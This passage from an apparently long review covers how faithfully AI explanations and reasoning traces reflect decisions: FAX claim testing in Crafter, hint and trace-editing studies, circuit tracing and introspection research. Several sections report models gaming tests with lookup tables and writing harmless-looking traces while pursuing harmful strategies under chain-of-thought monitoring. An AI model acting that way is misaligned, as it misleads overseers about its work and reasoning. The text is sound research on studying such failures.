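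All four tools can supply material for the draft, but only the last two can confirm it. Kim and colleagues call these two "inherently faithful" because running the policy shows whether their output is true. For example, the output that policy π chooses action a in the edited state s′ is correct exactly when π(s′) = a. SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS have no such direct check. An inherently faithful tool does not necessarily give a full account of the decision. One successful edit shows that a change was enough to alter the action, but other changes might have altered it too.

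After the language model has written a draft, FAX continues in five steps:

1. The language model splits the draft into separate claims about the policy. One example is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron.
2. It notes what supports each claim. Anything based only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or its own general knowledge needs a test.
3. It plans up to three tests for each claim, choosing ones that could contradict it. For the pickaxe, it might remove everything related to iron from the scene.
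4. It runs the tests and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. If the agent still makes the pickaxe with no iron around, the claim is refuted.
5. It writes the final explanation. Corroborated claims can stay, refuted ones go or change, and inconclusive ones disappear or carry a warning.

### CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

To test FAX, Kim and colleagues needed agents whose behavior could not be explained from general knowledge. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, and trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker goes after diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as many things as it can, and Pacifist avoids attacking monsters. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench contains questions about these policies in 41 scenarios: 10 why-questions, 11 what-if questions, 10 about when the agent would do something, and 10 about its plans. In one scenario, the user asks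 why the agent made a pickaxe and not a sword.

The faithfulness score works as follows. A judging language model reads the situation, the question and the explanation. It then writes five predictions, each consisting of a change to the situation and the action that the explanation implies. The researchers make each change and run the policy. The score is the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/5) Σ 1[π(sᵢ′) = aᵢ]

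Here sᵢ′ is the situation after the i-th change, aᵢ is the predicted action, and the bracket again equals 1 for a match. If an explanation leads to two correct predictions out of five, it scores 0.4. The judge chooses the tests but does not decide whether the predictions are right.

Other scores, also from a language model, rate how fluent and informative the text is. The averages over all 41 scenarios were:

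| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, no tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection in place of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Without tools, the language model's only information about the policy was the action the policy chose in the current situation and the relative values of its top actions. The explanations were almost perfectly fluent, but 86% of the predictions based on them were wrong. Access to the tools barely helped unless FAX also tested the claims. The tools' raw output was the strongest baseline and scored slightly higher than any of the untested polished explanations.

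Writing a second draft does not by itself explain FAX's higher scores. In the version with general reflection, the language model started from the same drafts as FAX but only considered which parts to keep or change. In a separate round of scoring, FAX beat this version by 0.22 on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and scored higher in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Reflection did not improve on the original draft. But no version received the same number of extra policy runs that were not aimed at particular claims, so some of the gain may come from having more data about the agent.

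FAX can also distinguish agents that act alike. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two policies chose the same action in the same situation but received different explanations. A network trained only on players' remarks could not make this distinction.

### What the score leaves out

The main weakness of the score is that the tests depend on the explanation being scored. Suppose one explanation of the warehouse robot is "it drives on when the crossing is empty and unmarked". The judge might write five variations on an empty crossing, and the robot would drive on in all of them, for a score of 1. A second explanation might correctly describe how the painted line, the battery and a late parcel interact, but the judge would have to make harder predictions from it and could easily get two wrong. The first explanation would score higher even though it doesn't explain why the robot waits.

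Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading faithfulness together with informativeness. That helps only a little, because the judge is told to ignore whether the explanation is true when scoring informativeness. Plain prompting scored 0.85 on informativeness. Using the same test situations for every explanation would be a better complement, as the researchers suggest.

FAX may have another advantage because it checks its claims by editing the situation, which is also how the score tests explanations. An explanation can therefore already include the outcome of an edit that the judge later chooses. In separate tests on tables of personal data, the researchers gave less credit for predictions that copied an edit straight from the explanation, but the Crafter score gives full credit for every correct prediction.

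For these reasons, 0.46 is useful for comparing methods but does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. The score also varies between runs and between judges. It fell to 0.40 when the same judge scored the same FAX explanations again with new predictions, and to 0.28 when a smaller language model was the judge, although FAX still ranked first both times. Each prediction covers only the agent's next action, even when the explanation describes a long-term plan. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether FAX helps people understand an agent.

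The tests on tables of data show how general knowledge can inflate such scores. The task was to explain systems that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, and a random explanation would score about 0.5. Plain prompting, without access to the systems, scored 0.74, slightly more than FAX's 0.70. The language model had already learned that high blood sugar suggests diabetes, and so had the system it was explaining. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each system and retrained it, plain prompting no longer scored higher than FAX, which scored 0.71. This change came mostly from the data on reoffending. Retraining also changed the systems in other ways, so the researchers treat the result as a diagnosis, not proof.

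FAX also used about 38,700 tokens (units of text) per question, compared with about 6,000 for a language model with free use of the tools. It requires permission to run the agent and a way to edit the agent's input. This is simple in Crafter, where the policy's input consists of 104 named features. For a robot that works from camera images, someone would first have to build an editor that produces realistic scenes.

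With such an editor, FAX could reject a draft explanation that the warehouse robot was waiting for the other robot. It could then search for changes that make the robot go, which could lead to the painted line. If the tools cannot edit the line, FAX could still reject the wrong explanation but could not find the right one.

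## Reasoning a language-model agent writes before it acts

Most language-model agents write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token can depend on all the text before it. The trace is therefore part of the agent's input when it writes its answer or tool call, so it can be one of the causes of the action, unlike a justification written afterwards.

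The trace may still have little influence on the model's action, because the model can also use the original prompt. Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot, and its prompt describes the crossing, including the other robot and the painted line. The model writes "Another robot is near, so I should wait" and then the command "wait". This trace could mislead a supervisor in two ways. The model might have written the same command whatever the trace contained. Or the command might depend on the trace, but the model wrote the trace because of the painted line rather than the other robot. Researchers therefore need to test both what caused the model to write the trace and whether the trace affected the command.

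### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a cue, such as a sentence in which a professor favours one of the options. If the model switches to that option when given the cue, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue.

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used prompts whose example questions always had the correct option in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. The models' reasoning traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

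Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with six kinds of hint. The usual score is

mention rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint / all switched answers

When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint roughly 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was about 39%.

These rates vary across models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The measured rate also depends on who or what judges whether a trace mentions the hint. In related work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

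A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Changing the trace

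Intervention tests change the trace itself, unlike hint tests, which change the prompt. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

A model can often reach the same answer without a particular step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 after "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a trace about the square root of 144, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. They also warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may not show how the model normally reasons. Blurred images cause the same problem in saliency maps.

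Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how task difficulty affects the trace's influence on the answer. They took traces that had led a model to correct answers, corrupted one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

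| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. The columns are not perfectly comparable because the school mathematics questions had corrupted numbers, while the other two sets had false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore also corrupted numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics.

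Human annotators found that the automatic labels overstated the effect for the hardest tasks. In a random sample, they judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The human figures were 15% for the exam questions and zero for school mathematics, so the order of the three kinds of task stayed the same. All three models are small, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

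A low score can mean that the model ignored its trace or that it read the trace carefully enough to catch the mistake. DeepSeek's low scores may partly reflect training that encouraged it to check its work. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) shows a similar effect in an agent. It used 400 pairs of possible actions in a simulated household and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time before it was trained to evaluate actions and 28.25% of the time afterward. The trained model is safer, but an inserted trace affects its actions less.

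Other experiments with agents show that traces can strongly affect actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When the agents wrote their own reasoning, they moved the unlocked file in some pairs and never moved the locked one. When they instead received the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

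In another version, the history included a change to the lock, so the agent had to work out the lock's current state. When the history changed but the reasoning was held fixed, Qwen3-8B's decision about whether to move the file differed in at most two pairs. The action therefore depended almost entirely on the supplied reasoning, but this result doesn't explain why an agent writes particular reasoning.

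### Which steps change the answer

A trace can contain hundreds of steps, and most of them may make no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by how much it changes the chance that the model reaches its final answer:

importance of step a = P(final answer | text so far, plus a) − P(final answer | text so far)

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of an action. The text so far is the state, the next step is the action, and the reward is 1 if the model ends with the same answer as in the original trace. To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers had the model continue the text 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it.

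One trace for a geometry problem contains two similar-looking steps. In the first, the model writes that it may have misunderstood the problem and will check again. In the second, it writes that its coordinates for point A may be wrong. The first step has no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raises it from about 52% to about 94% because it leads the model to find a sign error. The second step's importance is therefore 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

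Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. In one set of traces from a small model, only 1.8% of steps met this standard. The researchers asked language-model judges to find these steps by reading the traces. Larger judges did better than chance, but even the best scored only about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow.

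Training the judges on examples helped mainly with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. Du and colleagues point out that consequential steps may be easier to find when the answer is wrong, because a model often states a wrong answer suddenly at the end. The steps that lead to a correct solution are much harder to recognise.

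A step can score low on this measure and still be logically necessary. Suppose a model always works out the first half of a calculation before the second. If the researchers rerun it from just before the first half, it will work out that half again and reach the same answer. The step therefore has no measured importance, even though the model might fail if it had to skip it.

Du and colleagues applied the same measure to a hint test. They gave a small model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when a cue favoured one answer. In many cases the cue had fixed the answer before the model began to reason, so even a step that mentioned the cue could have no effect.

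A model may also settle on an answer partway through a trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens, which converts a network's internal activity into probabilities for the next word. At each step, the researchers checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two checks gave the same result at only 61.9% of steps.

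In 58% of the mismatches the study detected, the model kept writing although its internal estimate of the answer barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps had almost no effect on accuracy. But some mismatches are expected, because a good derivation normally states its answer only at the end. The study shows that later text often doesn't influence the answer, but the earlier text may have been essential.

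*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents in a grid world. An agent's preferences among actions settled well before the end of its reasoning trace, but editing the trace could still change them strongly.

### From the prompt to the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) combines these ideas into three requirements. P is the prompt, C is the reasoning trace and A is the answer.

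- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the trace.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the trace is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so changing the trace can change the answer.

A reader can predict the robot's command from the trace "Another robot is near, so I should wait", so the trace is sufficient. If removing the mention of a painted line from the prompt changes the command but not the trace, the trace is incomplete. If the robot would still wait after someone replaced the trace with "The crossing is clear, so I should go", the trace wasn't necessary for the command.

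Jia and colleagues estimate how much an answer depends on the prompt and how much on the trace by calculating the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each. They checked their measures on two models, one with hints mentioned in 89.4% of its traces and the other in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures correctly ranked the first model as more faithful, but a measure based on hiding the trace reversed the order. This check is limited because it used only two models.

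The researchers also tried to make models route more information through their traces. In one experiment, they trained a model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. In their most successful method, only the trace contributed directly to the weight updates, which made the model mention the hint much more often.

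A model might mention a hint without using that part of the trace. To check, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the trace. For the ordinarily trained model, the copy in the prompt had more influence, and the gap grew during training. For the model trained with the new method, the copy in the trace had about as much influence as the copy in the prompt, or more.

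In another experiment, models were rewarded for repairing faulty code so that it passed a visible set of tests. They learned to write lookup tables of the expected answers, which passed those tests but often failed hidden ones. With ordinary training, the models' traces almost never revealed this trick. With the new method, many more traces revealed it, but the models still used it.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace can make the trace less faithful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the training reward depended partly on monitoring of the trace. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out harmful strategies.

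### Robots that reason before moving

For robots, researchers can compare the trace with what the cameras show and how the robot moves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* studies driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then produce a path for the vehicle. The researchers checked five links, including whether the description matches the scene and whether the path follows from the justification. They trained a separate model to make these checks and used its scores as rewards to train the driving model.

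On about 20,000 held-out driving situations in Germany, 27.7% of the original model's outputs passed all five checks. Training only for an accurate path raised this to 43.4%, and adding consistency rewards raised it to 61.4% but made the path slightly less accurate. The language model Gemini judged these results and had also labelled the examples used to train the checking model, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences.

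A harder test used 66 scenes with an added hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. In one scene, a model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it needed to slow down for a cyclist, but it planned a path in which the car sped up. The model trained for consistency correctly described the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for an existing driving model, a difference of about two scenes.

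The researchers prove that a trace that controls the action would pass their checks if the checks were perfect. But a trace could also pass without controlling the action. For example, a driving model could choose its path directly from the camera image and also write a consistent justification.

### Poker players' stated reasons

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made similar checks on language models that play Texas Hold'em poker against each other and against programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, an agent writes a short explanation and a structured record of its chosen action and its assessment of the situation. It also keeps profiles of its opponents, with ratings for traits such as aggressiveness.

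Poker makes some of these statements easy to check. If there are 80 chips in the pot and a player must pay 20 to stay in, the payment is 20% of the final pot of 100. Ignoring later bets, staying in is worthwhile if the player has more than a 20% chance of winning. A program can estimate this chance and compare it with the agent's stated reasons and its move.

A rule-based program and a language-model judge checked the explanations for contradictions and missing reasons, and the researchers sorted them into faithful, rationalised and uncertain. Most explanations counted as faithful before any shared cards were dealt. Far more counted as rationalised once the shared cards appeared, and the proportions stayed similar for the rest of the hand.

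This is evidence about consistency, but it doesn't show what caused a move. An agent might cite the correct odds but choose by habit. It might also misjudge its hand, honestly report that judgment and act on it. The check could then label the explanation as rationalised even though it gave the agent's real reason. Hands are harder to judge after the shared cards appear, so some of the increase may come from poor play.

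The judges were also only moderately reliable, as their faithfulness scores correlated with the rule-based scores at 0.29 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement because the judges read the explanations, while the rules assessed only the moves. Agreement was weaker after the shared cards appeared.

To test whether the opponent profiles had a causal effect, the researchers raised or lowered a trait in an agent's profile of an opponent and reran the same decision. The agent's action changed about 26% of the time for aggressiveness and 27% for risk tolerance, and nearly 90% of the shifts were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore affected how the agents played, but the researchers did not alter the agents' stated reasons for their moves in the same way.

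### Does a trace explain the decision?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's decision. They say a trace is faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the trace discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. They found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought used methods or safety arguments that depended on traces being faithful.

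Barez and colleagues mainly argue that a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences. For example, a model may recall a fact and calculate it at the same time but describe only the calculation. They require a trace to include all the important causes, but not every computation.

This standard is too strict in requiring a faithful trace to be sound, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. Some of their evidence also concerns a different kind of explanation. In one example, a model describes how it added two numbers only after giving the answer.

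*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defends traces against the evidence from hint tests by arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that changed the answer.

In an invented example, a warehouse agent normally sends a parcel to bay 2. When its prompt adds that the shift manager favours bay 4, the agent looks more closely at bay 4, notices that it has a charger and sends the parcel there. Its trace mentions the charger but not the manager. The trace gives a real reason for the choice if the agent would have stayed with bay 2 had bay 4 lacked a charger. A hint test would still count the trace as unfaithful because it omits the manager's preference.

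Whether this trace is a good explanation depends on the question. It correctly explains what made bay 4 suitable, but not why the agent stopped choosing bay 2. Researchers also use "completeness" in two ways. If the manager's opinion affected the choice only through what the agent wrote, the trace meets the requirement of Jia, Benton and Easley, because the prompt adds no information about the choice beyond what is in the trace. It fails the requirement of Barez and colleagues, because it omits an important cause.

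This defence works only when the hint acts through the trace. In the arithmetic experiment, the ordinarily trained model relied more on the hint in the prompt than on the copy in its trace, which means much of the hint's influence bypassed the trace. The experiment with personal conflicts also suggests that a cue can fix an answer before the model writes its trace, but this evidence is weaker because each rerun still included the cue, and the model could have written an equivalent argument each time.

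A trace that mentions a hint may still be unfaithful, because its other steps may have no influence or it may omit another important cause. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on unchecked traces, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary agents' traces are misleading.

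Other evidence also supports checking more than the text of the reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal activity. For one model, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.9% across five datasets, compared with about 57.5% for a language-model judge that read only the text and 50% for guessing. The classifier still made many mistakes, and it needs access to the model's internals.

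Barez and colleagues also accept that traces can be useful without being complete explanations. On a hard task, a model may need to write out intermediate results to reach an answer. The trace then contributes to the decision, but its wording may still not show how. They cite studies in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler tokens, which suggests that extra text can help by letting a model do more computation.

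For the warehouse robot, an engineer needs to run two tests. In the first, the engineer keeps the prompt and replaces the trace with "The crossing is clear, so I should go". If the robot goes, the trace can control the command. In the second, the engineer restores the original setup, removes the painted line from the prompt and lets the model write a new trace. If the model now writes that the crossing is clear and the robot goes, although the other robot is still in the prompt, then the painted line led the model to write the original sentence about the other robot.

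## A language model's explanation of its own decision afterwards

A user can also ask a language model to explain a decision it has already made. Unlike a reasoning trace, this explanation comes too late to have affected the decision. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of how such an explanation can go wrong. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

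That is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Some internal features estimated that the sum was near 92. Others looked up the last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together these gave 95.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own internal method for doing arithmetic.

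### How researchers traced the addition

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the technique behind this finding. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement model to imitate part of the original network. It consists of features, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as "this number ends in 9". The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
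2. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the answer. This gives an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the prompt to the answer.
3. They remove the parts of the graph that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

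The last step matters because the replacement model is a surrogate and may work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which was unexpectedly active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. The model gave the year as 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the year changed to 1998, which shows that the addition feature helps to set the last digit.

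The technique gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs cover a small fraction of what the network does. The model may therefore have computed 95 in other ways too.

### Using explanations to predict a model

The model's explanation was wrong about the computation, but it would still help someone predict the model's answers. An observer who thought the model carried the 1 would expect it to answer 85 for 47 + 38, and so would an observer who knew the real method.

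Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help with predictions of this kind. Their score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.33. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives almost the same score, 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means it made predictions worse.

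In January 2026, the researchers tested 18 models from five families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the models answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. The seventh contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided medically impossible patients. They also chose the pairs without looking at the explanations, so that a vague explanation would not lead to easier tests, which could happen in the evaluation of FAX.

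Five language models, four of them among the 18 tested, then predicted each tested model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The prompts randomly placed the explanation before or after the answer, so the results cover both orders.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
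| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. For the Qwen models, the explanations helped predictors more than the reasoning traces did, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long and harder to use.

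Scores differed widely between subjects, with 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a score of −30.4%.

### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition. An explanation counted even if the predictors were also wrong without it, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

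One of these cases is the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the researchers swapped the men and the women. In the full transcript, GPT-5.2 argued that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. The principle of not taking active measures comes from Claude Opus 4.5's explanation of the same choice, though the paper's main text attributes it to GPT-5.2. Claude also chose to swerve after the swap.

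In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out a cause of its prediction. It predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000 and gave her executive job as the main reason. When the researchers changed her from white to Black and from never married to divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across all the income questions, however, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not.

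Each model answered each question only once, so some apparent contradictions could be due to chance. To check, the researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the best score any predictor could achieve. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while their actual scores were about 35%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

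### Swapping explanations between models

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change in 35% of cases without the explanation and 18% with it. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have the same effect.

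Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher for all five families. The drop was largest for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%, and smallest for the Gemma 3 models, from 35.0% to 33.2%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's emphasized her low salary and junior post for someone of her age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about both models when they had each model's own explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

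Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The Gemma models show this advantage even though they write no reasoning trace, so rereading a trace cannot fully explain it. But explanations swapped in from other models kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from information another model could also supply.

The rest doesn't require a model to examine its own decision either. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees often leave, this could influence both its prediction and any explanation it writes about employees. The explanation would then be a good guide to its other predictions, even if the model wrote it without access to the computation that produced the original prediction.

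### Privileged access

The privileged access hypothesis is that a model can learn to explain its own internal computations more accurately than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested it by training models on the results of experiments inside a fixed target model, Llama-3.1-8B. They set three tasks:

- **Describing features:** The explainer receives a direction in the target's internal activity and has to describe the kind of text that activates it. A direction that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names.
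- **Predicting interventions:** The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", but replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Predicting deletions:** The explainer has to predict what happens to the answer when the researchers delete part of the prompt, such as a hint.

A copy of the target generally learned these tasks better than other models, including a much larger one. The tasks are a stricter test than predicting answers to similar questions, because the correct responses depend on measurements inside the network or on reruns with part of the prompt missing. The table gives two scores out of 100 for the first task. The first is a language model's rating of how well the descriptions match reference descriptions. The second measures how well the descriptions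 predict the target's activity on a kind of input that the explainers had not trained on.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The two closely related Llama models did about as well as the copy on the first score, and Llama-3-8B matched it on the second. The larger Llama represents information differently, so it needed an extra layer to translate the target's activity into its own format. Training this layer in advance raised the larger model's second score from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing an architecture and similar internal representations, which a close relative also has. Li and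 colleagues also found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target.

These explainers are useful whichever reading is correct, but they are specially trained copies. Without that training, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40.1 on the first measure, even when the researchers kept the best of five attempts. The results therefore give little reason to trust an ordinary model's explanations of itself.

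### Doubts about introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that earlier studies have not shown that models can monitor their own internal states. They say that introspection requires a model's report to depend on internal information that nobody could work out from the input, and that the model must not only use its internal states but also represent facts about them.

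Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences correctly more often than chance. But a simple classifier that received only the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well. In a related version, Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model then did little better than always choosing the more common label.

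In the second experiment, Lindsey (2025) added a pattern representing a concept to the activity of Claude models, and the models sometimes reported the change. Singh and colleagues could not rerun the experiment on the same models, so they used four models with public weights. They also added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its activity. The models often reported an alteration in these trials too, even though their instructions explained the difference between an alteration and the effect of a prompt. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

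Singh and colleagues did not test specially trained explainers, such as those of Li and colleagues. Their second condition is stricter than faithfulness requires, since a thermometer's reading can be accurate even though the thermometer doesn't represent its own state. Their first condition matters more here, because if a model could write an explanation from the input alone, an outside observer could have given the supervisor the same information.

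Reports can also change with the wording around them. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models act as agents on an impossible task, submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each tool call, the models also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was presented as resetting the agent's processing state and clearing away strain, but it only returned a message.

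The agents' ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used this tool, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool described as only checking the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the full effect, even when the tool's message was neutral. The effect persisted in two of the four models when Szeider told them to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task.

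These ratings are reports about a state, so they do not show that the agents would give false reasons for their actions. The ratings might be faithful to some internal state that the wording had changed. But no agent completed the task, so a supervisor who took the lower ratings as a sign of progress would have been wrong.

### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach translates a model's internal activity into words without asking the model for an explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two more models, both built from the one they are studying. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the original model's internal state at one point in a text. The first model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. The second, the reconstructor,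 tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

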